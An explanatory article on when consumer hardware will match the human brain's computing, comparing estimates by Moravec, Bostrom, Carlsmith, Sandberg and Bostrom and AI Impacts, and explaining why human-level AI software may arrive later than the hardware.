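# When consumer hardware will run human-level AI, and why the software may come later

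## What has to happen before a home computer can run human-level AI?

Human-level AI is AI that can do essentially every intellectual task a person can do, about as well. Running it at home requires a computer that is powerful enough and that a private person can afford, and a program that makes such a computer intelligent. Since the 1990s, forecasters have tried to predict when the computer will be available. They estimate how much computing the human brain does, look up how much computing a dollar buys, and extend the price trend until an affordable computer matches the brain estimate. The resulting year is a forecast for the hardware alone, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

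Four separate events lie behind such forecasts, and each deserves a name:

- The supercomputer date: the largest machines in the world match the brain's computing.
- The home-hardware date: a machine at a consumer price, from about $1,000 to a few thousand, matches it too.
- The software date: someone, somewhere, has a program that performs at human level, on whatever machine it takes.
- The home-AI date: that program, or an equally able successor, runs on the consumer machine.

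The gap between when a supercomputer can run human-level AI and when a home computer can is mostly a matter of price. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person while millions of actual people were available for less. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) added a stage in between, because AI researchers did not get to use the world's best machines. He allowed up to ten more years before they had equally good ones. That delay has largely gone, because AI companies now build some of the largest computing centres for themselves.

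The software date is harder to predict because there is no price trend to extrapolate. Brain-equivalent hardware is a machine whose speed and memory match an estimate of what the brain uses, whether or not it has a program that makes it intelligent. If the software arrives after this hardware, the years in between are the software lag. According to Dettmers (2015), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a lag of about ten years, with the hardware arriving in 2020 and the software in 2030.

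The lag could also be negative. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that good software can compensate for weak hardware and vice versa. A program that used its hardware more efficiently than the brain does could reach human level on a machine less powerful than the brain. A wasteful program might need many times the brain's computing power, so a home computer that only matched the brain could not run it. Human-level AI will therefore run at home only once the program exists and a home computer is powerful enough for that program.

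For models below human level, this last step can already be measured. Using data up to August 2025, the research institute Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmark tests.

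### Speed, memory and bandwidth

Speed is the number of basic steps a machine performs in a second. Forecasts from the 1990s use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and newer ones use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers in a format like scientific notation. Moravec rated a person's own general-purpose calculating at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. The V100, a data-centre graphics chip, reaches up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations a second, according to Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

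Memory is how much data the machine can hold ready for use. Moravec's example is the early Macintosh, which Apple sold for years at the same speed, half a MIPS, but with increasing memory. The original seemed very fast, but its eighth of a megabyte had room only for small programs. The last of the line had four megabytes and ran much larger programs, but intolerably slowly. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces, and they should all fit in memory at once. Nine billion weights at two bytes each take up 18 gigabytes, which is about the scale of an ordinary home machine in 2026. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a paper on running AI on personal devices, lists a $999 Mac Mini and a $599 Radeon graphics card that run models of up to nine billion weights within 16 to 24 gigabytes.

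Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can read from its memory. This often limits a language model's speed, in which case faster arithmetic doesn't help. To produce each word or piece of a word, an ordinary model reads all of its weights once, though some newer designs read only part of them. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the bandwidth of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, at about 10¹² bytes a second. At that rate, reading 18 gigabytes of weights takes 18 thousandths of a second, which limits the card to about 55 words or pieces of words a second for a single user.

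A machine has to match the brain in more than speed. Carlsmith estimates only FLOP/s and assumes that everything else is in ample supply, and he warns that his figures alone don't show which actual computers would suffice. He mentions Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every connection. Izhikevich's program instead regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step, which saves memory but requires much more arithmetic.

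Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, and larger computers do not always offer more of it. On Carlsmith's round figures, a V100 at about $10,000 gave 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for $1 billion, gave 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per dollar, one twenty-fifth as much, though the $1 billion also paid for developing the technology.

### Training and inference

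Training produces a model's weights, and inference is running the finished model. Training takes far more computation. Carlsmith reports that ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A home computer that sustained 10¹³ FLOP/s would classify the picture in a thousandth of a second. Training the network on the same computer would take eleven or twelve days, even though ResNet-152 is tiny by present standards.

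Each new radiologist has to study from scratch, but a home computer doesn't have to repeat a model's training, because anyone with the file can copy the trained model. In 1998, Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on big machines, perhaps supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, and then copy the results into large numbers of robots. Developers of language models now work in much this way.

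A home computer therefore only has to run human-level AI, not train it. When the software arrives depends on the computers developers can train on, and on their data and ideas, while when it can run at home depends on what inference requires. A forecast that compares a $1,000 computer with a working brain is only about inference. Carlsmith makes an old objection to hardware forecasts more specific by pointing out that a developer may have enough hardware to run a system but not enough to train it, and training is how developers get software they wouldn't know how to write by hand.

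### The forecasting formula

Let H be the price-performance that a human-level machine requires at a given budget, C the price-performance that buyers get today, and R the factor by which price-performance grows in a year. The wait in years, T, is

T = log(H/C) / log(R)

The calculation works like compound interest. After T years, a dollar buys C × Rᵀ. Setting this equal to H and solving for T gives the number of years needed. Logarithms of any base give the same answer.

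As a hypothetical example, if human-level performance requires a machine a thousand times as fast as the one $1,000 buys now, the wait is almost exactly ten doubling times, because ten doublings multiply speed by 1,024.

| Price-performance doubles every | Yearly growth factor R | Wait for a thousandfold gain | Extra wait if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.00 | 10 years | 3.3 years |
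| 2 years | 1.41 | 20 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 years | 1.26 | 30 years | 10 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the computing required, so an estimate that is ten times too low adds only three and a third doublings, whereas an error in the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally. But estimates of the brain's computing differ by far more than a factor of ten. Carlsmith's favoured range alone runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a spread of over thirteen doublings, or about 27 years at one doubling every two years.

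The growth rate also changes over time. In 1998 Moravec wrote that the doubling time had shortened from two years after World War II to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months by the late 1990s. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a doubling about every two years for the graphics chips used in machine learning. AI Impacts, which uses the formula above, took R to lie anywhere between 1.16 and 1.78. A thousandfold gain takes 47 years at the lowest of those rates and 12 at the highest. With similarly wide ranges for H and C, AI Impacts put the arrival of human-level hardware somewhere between 2003 and 2058.

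The same formula gives the gap between the supercomputer and home-hardware dates. If a dollar buys equal speed in both markets, Moravec's $20 million machine is 20,000 times as fast as a $1,000 one. The home buyer then has to wait a little over fourteen doublings, which take about 14 years at one doubling a year or 29 years at one every two years. The forecast date therefore depends on the hardware price the forecaster assumes. AI Impacts asks when hardware will cost no more than a human worker, whom it prices at $100 an hour, or $2.6 million over the three years that a computer typically lasts. A forecast on this basis could come true about 23 years before the same performance cost $1,000, at a doubling every two years.

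The formula has no term for software, so T would come out the same even if nobody ever wrote a human-level program. Some forecasters add years to the result to make up for this. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, wrote that every such allowance he had seen seemed "to have been pulled from one's gut".

The second omission has the opposite effect. The formula treats the requirement H as fixed, but better methods lower it. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. For inference, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year through cheaper hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes three to four and a third years, while hardware alone, doubling every two years, would take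 twenty. The faster rate can't simply be put into the formula for a home computer, because it tracks the price of running benchmarks, which reflects economic forces as well as engineering. It also applies only after the software date, because until then there is no human-level program whose requirements could fall.

### Which "human level"?

The software date depends heavily on how a forecaster defines human-level. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2047. Another group made the same estimate for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace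 and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. They suggest that some people may think of physical work when they read "occupation", or may imagine employers actually adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

The gap has narrowed a little since. In the latest round, which the researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026, the years were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap is still 56 years, though the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. Both are stricter than this section's definition of human-level AI, because they cover more than intellectual work and require the machine to be better and cheaper than people.

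Other definitions use different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI, the industry's usual term for something close to human-level AI) and score systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034. Muehlhauser proposed a definition with adjustable parts, in which the machine should match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Because that cost limit is so high, software could meet the definition while the machine needed to run it was still far too expensive for a household.

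Human-level AI software may already exist under a loose enough definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample was small, and 52.4% of the researchers thought reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough.

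## How much computation and memory does a human brain represent?

Researchers have to estimate how much computing a human brain does because brain cells, unlike chips, don't execute instructions or multiply floating-point numbers. Each estimate starts from something neuroscientists can measure, such as the size of a piece of tissue or the number of connections between cells, and converts it into computer operations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published estimates, gives a range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s.

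Most of the estimates use the same few facts. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre called the axon to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. The strength of this effect differs from synapse to synapse and changes with experience. Counts of the synapses range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

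### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers had already learned to program. He chose the retina, the paper-thin layer at the back of the eye, which has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, signalling where brightness changes across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Robot vision programs did a similar job, so he could count the instructions they used:

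- One edge or motion detection takes about 100 instructions.
- A million detections, one for each fibre, take 100 million instructions.
- The retina seems to process about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is shaky. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the brain has only a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons would give 10¹² instructions a second. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's summary of his own study, puts the scaling factor between 10³ and 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's retina figure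 by that range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions a second for the whole brain.

The retina also does more than Moravec's programs did. It anticipates where a moving object will go, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the output of real retinal cells need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, because the computation required depends heavily on the size of the image and nobody has shown that the retina's work needs such large networks.

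Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions a second) against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best human player ever, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no measurement of that fraction. If the brain ran at 10¹⁷ instructions a second, Kasparov would have been using about one part in 33,000, which is not absurd, because the brain did not evolve to play chess. The check also assumes that Deep Blue used computation about as efficiently as a person does when choosing moves. The chess result is therefore compatible with Moravec's estimate, but also with much higher and lower figures.

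Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second) counts instructions, not floating-point operations. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted it to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, fitted to the speeds of real computers. Those computers scatter around the formula by a factor of a hundred or more, so the converted figure is not meaningfully lower than Moravec's.

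### Counting the signals at synapses

Bostrom started from the brain's parts. He took 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, assumed that a signal crosses every synapse 100 times a second, and let each signal carry 5 bits of information:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second, in effect counting one operation per bit. He thought this was close to an upper limit and that the true value might be much lower. Kurzweil calculated his estimate similarly, assuming 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second at each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, according to Sandberg and Bostrom.

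Bostrom's figure is a thousand times Moravec's, a difference of ten doublings in price-performance. One reason is that they were estimating the computation needed for different kinds of program. Moravec's total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. He conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second, but he had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons. Bostrom's total allows each neuron about a million operations a second and counts every signal, including those that only repeat what neighbouring cells are signalling.

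Bostrom suspected a great deal of such repetition, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together before their signal rises above the noise. He also saw no reason why the retina should be more repetitive than the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If anything, evolution had probably streamlined the retina more, because its job is simpler. He therefore took Moravec's lower figure seriously. But replacing a thousand neurons with a short program requires knowing what those neurons do, and researchers might learn that only after building human-level AI by a method that needs more computation.

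The firing rate is a second reason for the gap. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, a hundred to a thousand times less often than Bostrom assumed. With those rates, Bostrom's multiplication gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, which is within a factor of 25 of Moravec's result even if no signal is redundant. Bostrom estimated that tracking signals to the nearest millisecond would multiply the computation needed for an unoptimized simulation by ten, but he thought his other inputs were too high, which would largely offset the increase.

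### Copying a brain in detail

Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to run a copy of a particular brain. In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a brain's structure and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They would need to understand how each small part responds to the others from moment to moment, but not how the brain thinks. The computing required is the number of parts, times the operations needed to update one part, times the updates per second.

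The computation needed to simulate a brain depends on how detailed the model is. A model that sorts neurons into 10⁸ groups with 10¹³ connections between them needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A spiking network, which includes every neuron and 10¹⁵ connections, needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s according to Sandberg and Bostrom, although their own inputs (ten operations per connection, a thousand times a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. Simulating the electrical state of each neuron's many compartments needs 10²², and adding the chemicals of its metabolism raises this to 10²⁵. Modelling the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10⁴³. According to AI Impacts, participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report considered the levels at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ the most plausible.

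Each of these steps multiplies the computation required at least a thousandfold, so the estimate depends mainly on which biological details matter. Neuroscientists still do not know, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call this a central unresolved question. Details that may matter include glial cells, which are brain cells other than neurons, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change the activity of whole groups of cells.

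The question is hard to settle even for small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith could not point to a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025 models based on the map reproduced some specific behaviours, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, and models of a whole fruit-fly brain reproduced the known dynamics of some of its circuits. Researchers have also simulated networks nearly the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. These simulations use simplified neurons, and researchers have too little data to set their parameters correctly, so running one does not establish that its level of detail is sufficient.

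### Measuring communication instead

Messages passing between neurons are easier to count than the operations inside each neuron. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a large random network. It treats each synapse as a link and each spike that crosses it as one traversal. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Sequoia, the best computer on the benchmark's November 2014 list, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the bottom of that range.

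Communication may limit the brain more than calculation does. Axons take up much of its mass and energy, and natural selection would presumably have favored using those resources elsewhere if moving information were easy or unimportant. Large computers have the same problem, because the number of connections they need grows faster than the number of processors.

To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers and found that they typically achieved 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. A brain with the same ratio would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This conversion is the weakest part of the estimate. It assumes more than 500 floating-point operations for each spike at each synapse only because supercomputers can perform that many for each edge they traverse, and AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio.

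Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, got a much lower result from another comparison of communication. He loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100 chip. If the brain's calculating ability is in proportion to its communication, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough. Carlsmith reported both estimates without vetting either.

### Carlsmith's synthesis

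Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a method that models how neurons signal. He reasons that processes inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the chemistry.

At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike at a synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One operation is enough for a simple model of the effect, and a hundred allows for complications. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain. The upper figure is enough for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a detailed description of the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, though Carlsmith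 expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that model more detailed than necessary.

Carlsmith's range also has to cover learning, which he calls a significant source of uncertainty. He assumes that the brain's other kinds of signalling add little, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted. He could be wrong about either. A neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate a single neuron needed so much computation that a brain of such neurons might require 10²¹ FLOP/s. The requirement could also be lower, because noise and redundancy may make it unnecessary to model individual neurons, and because evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch to make it more efficient. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a figure below his range stronger than those for one above it.

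Carlsmith tried two other methods as checks. One resembles Moravec's but uses image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a small neural network, classifies a picture with 10⁹ operations, and people recognize about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires guessing how much of the brain does comparable work and how much better people are at it. In the most demanding case that Open Philanthropy published, the network corresponds to only 0.003 to 0.03% of the brain and needs a thousand times more computing to equal a person. That gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and only the upper end exceeds the main range. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", and the calculation is useful mainly for showing that the estimate exceeds 10¹⁷ only with such unfavourable guesses.

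The remaining check uses Landauer's principle from physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard FLOP/s. This limit might not apply to the brain, which need not erase information in the same way. Still, several of the experts were confident that matching the brain requires far less computation than the limit allows.

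Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do tasks as well as the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Both estimates assume the right software exists. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the way he found his experts probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures, which is a reason to give somewhat more weight to the upper part of his range.

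More recent papers still rely on these estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (January 2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ after noting that translating the brain's messy, partly random processes into FLOP/s involves several arbitrary choices. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which expresses the world's computing power in brain-equivalents, uses 10¹⁶, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and notes that the question has no canonical answer. Its range excludes Moravec's estimate and nearly all of the emulation levels. Neither paper offers new neuroscience that would narrow the overall range of estimates.

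### How much memory?

Moravec assumed that the brain stores most of its memories in its synapses and that each holds about one byte. Its 100 trillion synapses would then hold 100 terabytes, roughly four thousand times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. This is one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate, the same ratio that computers had kept since the 1940s, and he took the match as support for both numbers. A machine with that ratio runs through its whole memory in about a second, which is a convenient pace for the people using it. But the match is partly a result of his assuming one byte per synapse.

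Other estimates per synapse are lower. Sandberg and Bostrom cite theoretical models in which a synapse stores slightly under one bit, geometrical arguments for 3 to 5 bits, and a study of one type of large neuron that suggests 0.25 bits. With Moravec's number of synapses, 0.25 to 5 bits each would total about 3 to 63 terabytes. A copy of a brain needs much more, because it must also record which neurons connect to which. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network takes up 8,000 terabytes, at 8 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections.

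A person's learned knowledge may be far smaller than any of this. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people take in about 2 bits a second while awake. Over a lifetime that adds up to 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, or less than 200 megabytes. His experiments probably missed much of what a brain has to store, such as how to see and move, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of a human-level program. But it suggests that synapses could have far more capacity than such a program needs.

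Bostrom expected speed to be a bigger obstacle than memory, because a synapse holding about one byte would have to handle around 100 signals a second. At the firing rates Carlsmith prefers, the same synapse handles at most one signal a second, so a simulation would need at least as many bytes of memory as it processes signals each second. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits on large simulations of mammal brains are now memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips, rather than processing power.

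### Imitating neurons and doing the same tasks

| Source | Method | Main assumption | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Scale up robot vision programs from retina to brain | The brain does as much as 100,000 retinas | 10¹⁴ instructions | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Bostrom | Count signals at synapses | 100 signals a second at each synapse, none redundant | 10¹⁷ | About 1 byte per synapse |
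| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the brain as a spiking network | Individual neurons and connections are enough detail | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the electrical state of each neuron's compartments | Currents within the cell matter too | 10²² FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ bytes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the cell's metabolism as well | Its chemistry matters too | 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ bytes |
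| AI Impacts | Count spikes crossing synapses, then convert | Brains balance arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do | 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Not estimated |
| Carlsmith | Model how neurons signal | 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Not estimated |

Grace calculated that at 2015 hardware prices, running a brain would have cost about $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate and about $1 trillion an hour on Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating a brain down to its metabolism. Much of the difference arises because Moravec estimated the computation needed to do what a brain does, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to do it in the same way.

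Imitating a mechanism can take far more computing than doing its job. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' survey gives the example of the Z80, a simple microprocessor that a cheap chip from the early 2000s can imitate perfectly. By contrast, simulating a few large molecules and the couple of thousand smaller ones around them takes a powerful computer, even though the molecules compute nothing very useful. Similarly, a pocket calculator adds two numbers with a handful of operations, while an emulated brain would perform at least 10¹⁸ operations a second while working out the same sum.

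Preserving a particular person requires emulating their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary, which could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Human-level AI only has to do the tasks people can do, so estimates of the computation and memory needed for emulation are a poor basis for forecasting it.

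Even an accurate figure for the tasks would show only how much computing is enough, and less might do. Open Philanthropy compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting those in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues for a requirement towards the low end of these estimates. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to forecasting AI from biology at all.

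## When did forecasters expect the hardware, and when in the home?

Forecasters' dates for brain-equivalent hardware range from 2004 to 2087, partly because some forecasters meant supercomputers and others meant home computers. Their dates for a computer at a consumer price range only from 2019 to 2039.

### The largest machines

In 1998, Moravec wrote that the biggest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the 100 million MIPS he thought would match the brain. He expected their successors to be more than powerful enough ten years later. A hundredfold gain takes 6.6 doublings, so ten years allows 18 months for each. Moravec thought computer power was doubling every 12 months at the time, and at that rate the gain would take less than seven years.

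Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. He used two figures for the brain, Moravec's 10¹⁴ and his own 10¹⁷, and two doubling times, 12 and 18 months:

- Reaching 10¹⁴ takes a 67-fold gain, or about six doublings. Bostrom expected it between 2004 and 2008.
- Reaching 10¹⁷ takes a 67,000-fold gain, or about 16 doublings. He expected it in 2015 at the faster rate and 2024 at the slower one.

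He allowed an extra decade for AI laboratories to catch up, so they might have had to wait until 2018 for 10¹⁴ operations a second and until 2034 for 10¹⁷.

Bostrom was extending Moore's law, the observation that chip makers double the number of components on a chip at regular intervals. Forecasters often apply it to computing speed as well. Bostrom thought it had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Later forecasts would require studying which chips are physically possible, and they would be less certain. Both of his dates for 10¹⁷ fall after 2012, so by his own standard they are much less reliable than his dates for 10¹⁴.

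He later added four postscripts. In 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine of 10¹³ operations a second for 2000, which was on trend or slightly ahead. In 2000 he reported that IBM planned to build a computer, Blue Gene, that would exceed 10¹⁵ around 2005. By October 2005 the fastest machine, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴. That was about a quarter of the planned speed, but it exceeded Moravec's brain estimate within the period Bostrom had forecast.

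The 2005 postscript also raised the estimate of how much computing power might be needed. A project called Blue Brain planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail on a computer of about 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, some 77,000 times the speed of Blue Gene/L. At his two doubling times, supercomputers would reach that speed in about 2022 or 2030.

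In 2005 Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI to accompany the faster machines, and in 2008 he still saw no major one. The original paper outlined a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, by about 2033. In the 2008 postscript he explained that he had meant only to present the arguments in favour, and put the probability of superintelligence by then below 50%. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, so he presumably doubted that human-level AI would arrive by then either.

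### A $1,000 computer

Bostrom gave no date for home computers, but one can be calculated from his figures. When he wrote, a supercomputer that ran 3 × 10¹² operations a second cost $94 million. Getting the same speed for $1,000 requires a 94,000-fold gain in price-performance, which takes about 17 years at one doubling a year or 25 years at one every 18 months. Adding those years to his supercomputer dates puts a home computer of 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2021 and 2033, and one of 10¹⁷ between 2032 and 2049.

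Moravec expected cheap computers suitable for human-like robots in the 2020s, and 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030. According to him, the power available to a single AI program had doubled every year since 1990 and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS takes a 200,000-fold gain, or 17.6 doublings. The date then depends on which of Moravec's three doubling times one assumes. The last column below repeats the calculation for Bostrom's higher estimate for the brain.

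| Doubling time | When Moravec observed it | 500 MIPS grows to 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ a second) | 500 MIPS grows to 100 billion MIPS (10¹⁷ a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 2016 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 1980s | 2024 | 2039 |
| 24 months | After World War II | 2033 | 2053 |

Moravec's own date, the 2020s, corresponds to a doubling every 15 to 22 months. He was therefore assuming slower growth than he saw at the time, even though his graph of computing per $1,000 curved upwards, which he took as a hint that growth might speed up further.

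Moravec also answered engineers who expected the trend to end. He recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers had warned that chips were near their limits, because their smallest details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. The industry solved those problems and progress sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec replied that prototypes already in company laboratories could extend the trend for another decade, to chips of more than 100,000 MIPS. His estimate for the brain was still a thousand times higher. For the remaining ten doublings he relied partly on devices that worked only in laboratories, such as transistors that switch with single electrons.

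Moravec later pushed his dates back somewhat. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he estimated that a typical personal computer had to become at least a million times more powerful, and that this would take 30 or 40 years, until 2029 to 2039. By his 2008 update of the article, published in Scientific American under the same title, a home computer could do about 10,000 MIPS, which left a ten-thousandfold gap. He thought closing it would take another 20 or 30 years, until 2028 to 2038.

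Grace dates the update to 2009 and read it as predicting a later date than the 1998 forecast. She attributed this to Moravec's remark that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990. But the 1999 version already contains that remark, and the final date hardly changed between the two versions. The remark is also compatible with steady growth in price-performance. Moravec meant that researchers before 1990 had used each improvement to buy smaller and cheaper machines of the same power, whereas later buyers got more power for roughly the same money.

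The prices he quoted suggest growth slower than one doubling a year. His 1999 example was an Apple laptop that did 500 MIPS for $1,600, and his 2008 example did 10,000 MIPS for $1,099. That is a 29-fold gain in price-performance in about eight and a half years, or a doubling roughly every 21 months. At that rate, the remaining ten-thousandfold gain would take until about 2031.

Kurzweil gave earlier dates than Moravec, although he started from a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $4,000 computer to match the brain in 2019, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In a 2001 essay, he moved the date to 2023 but lowered the price to $1,000, according to a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004). In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected the $1,000 machine around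 2020.

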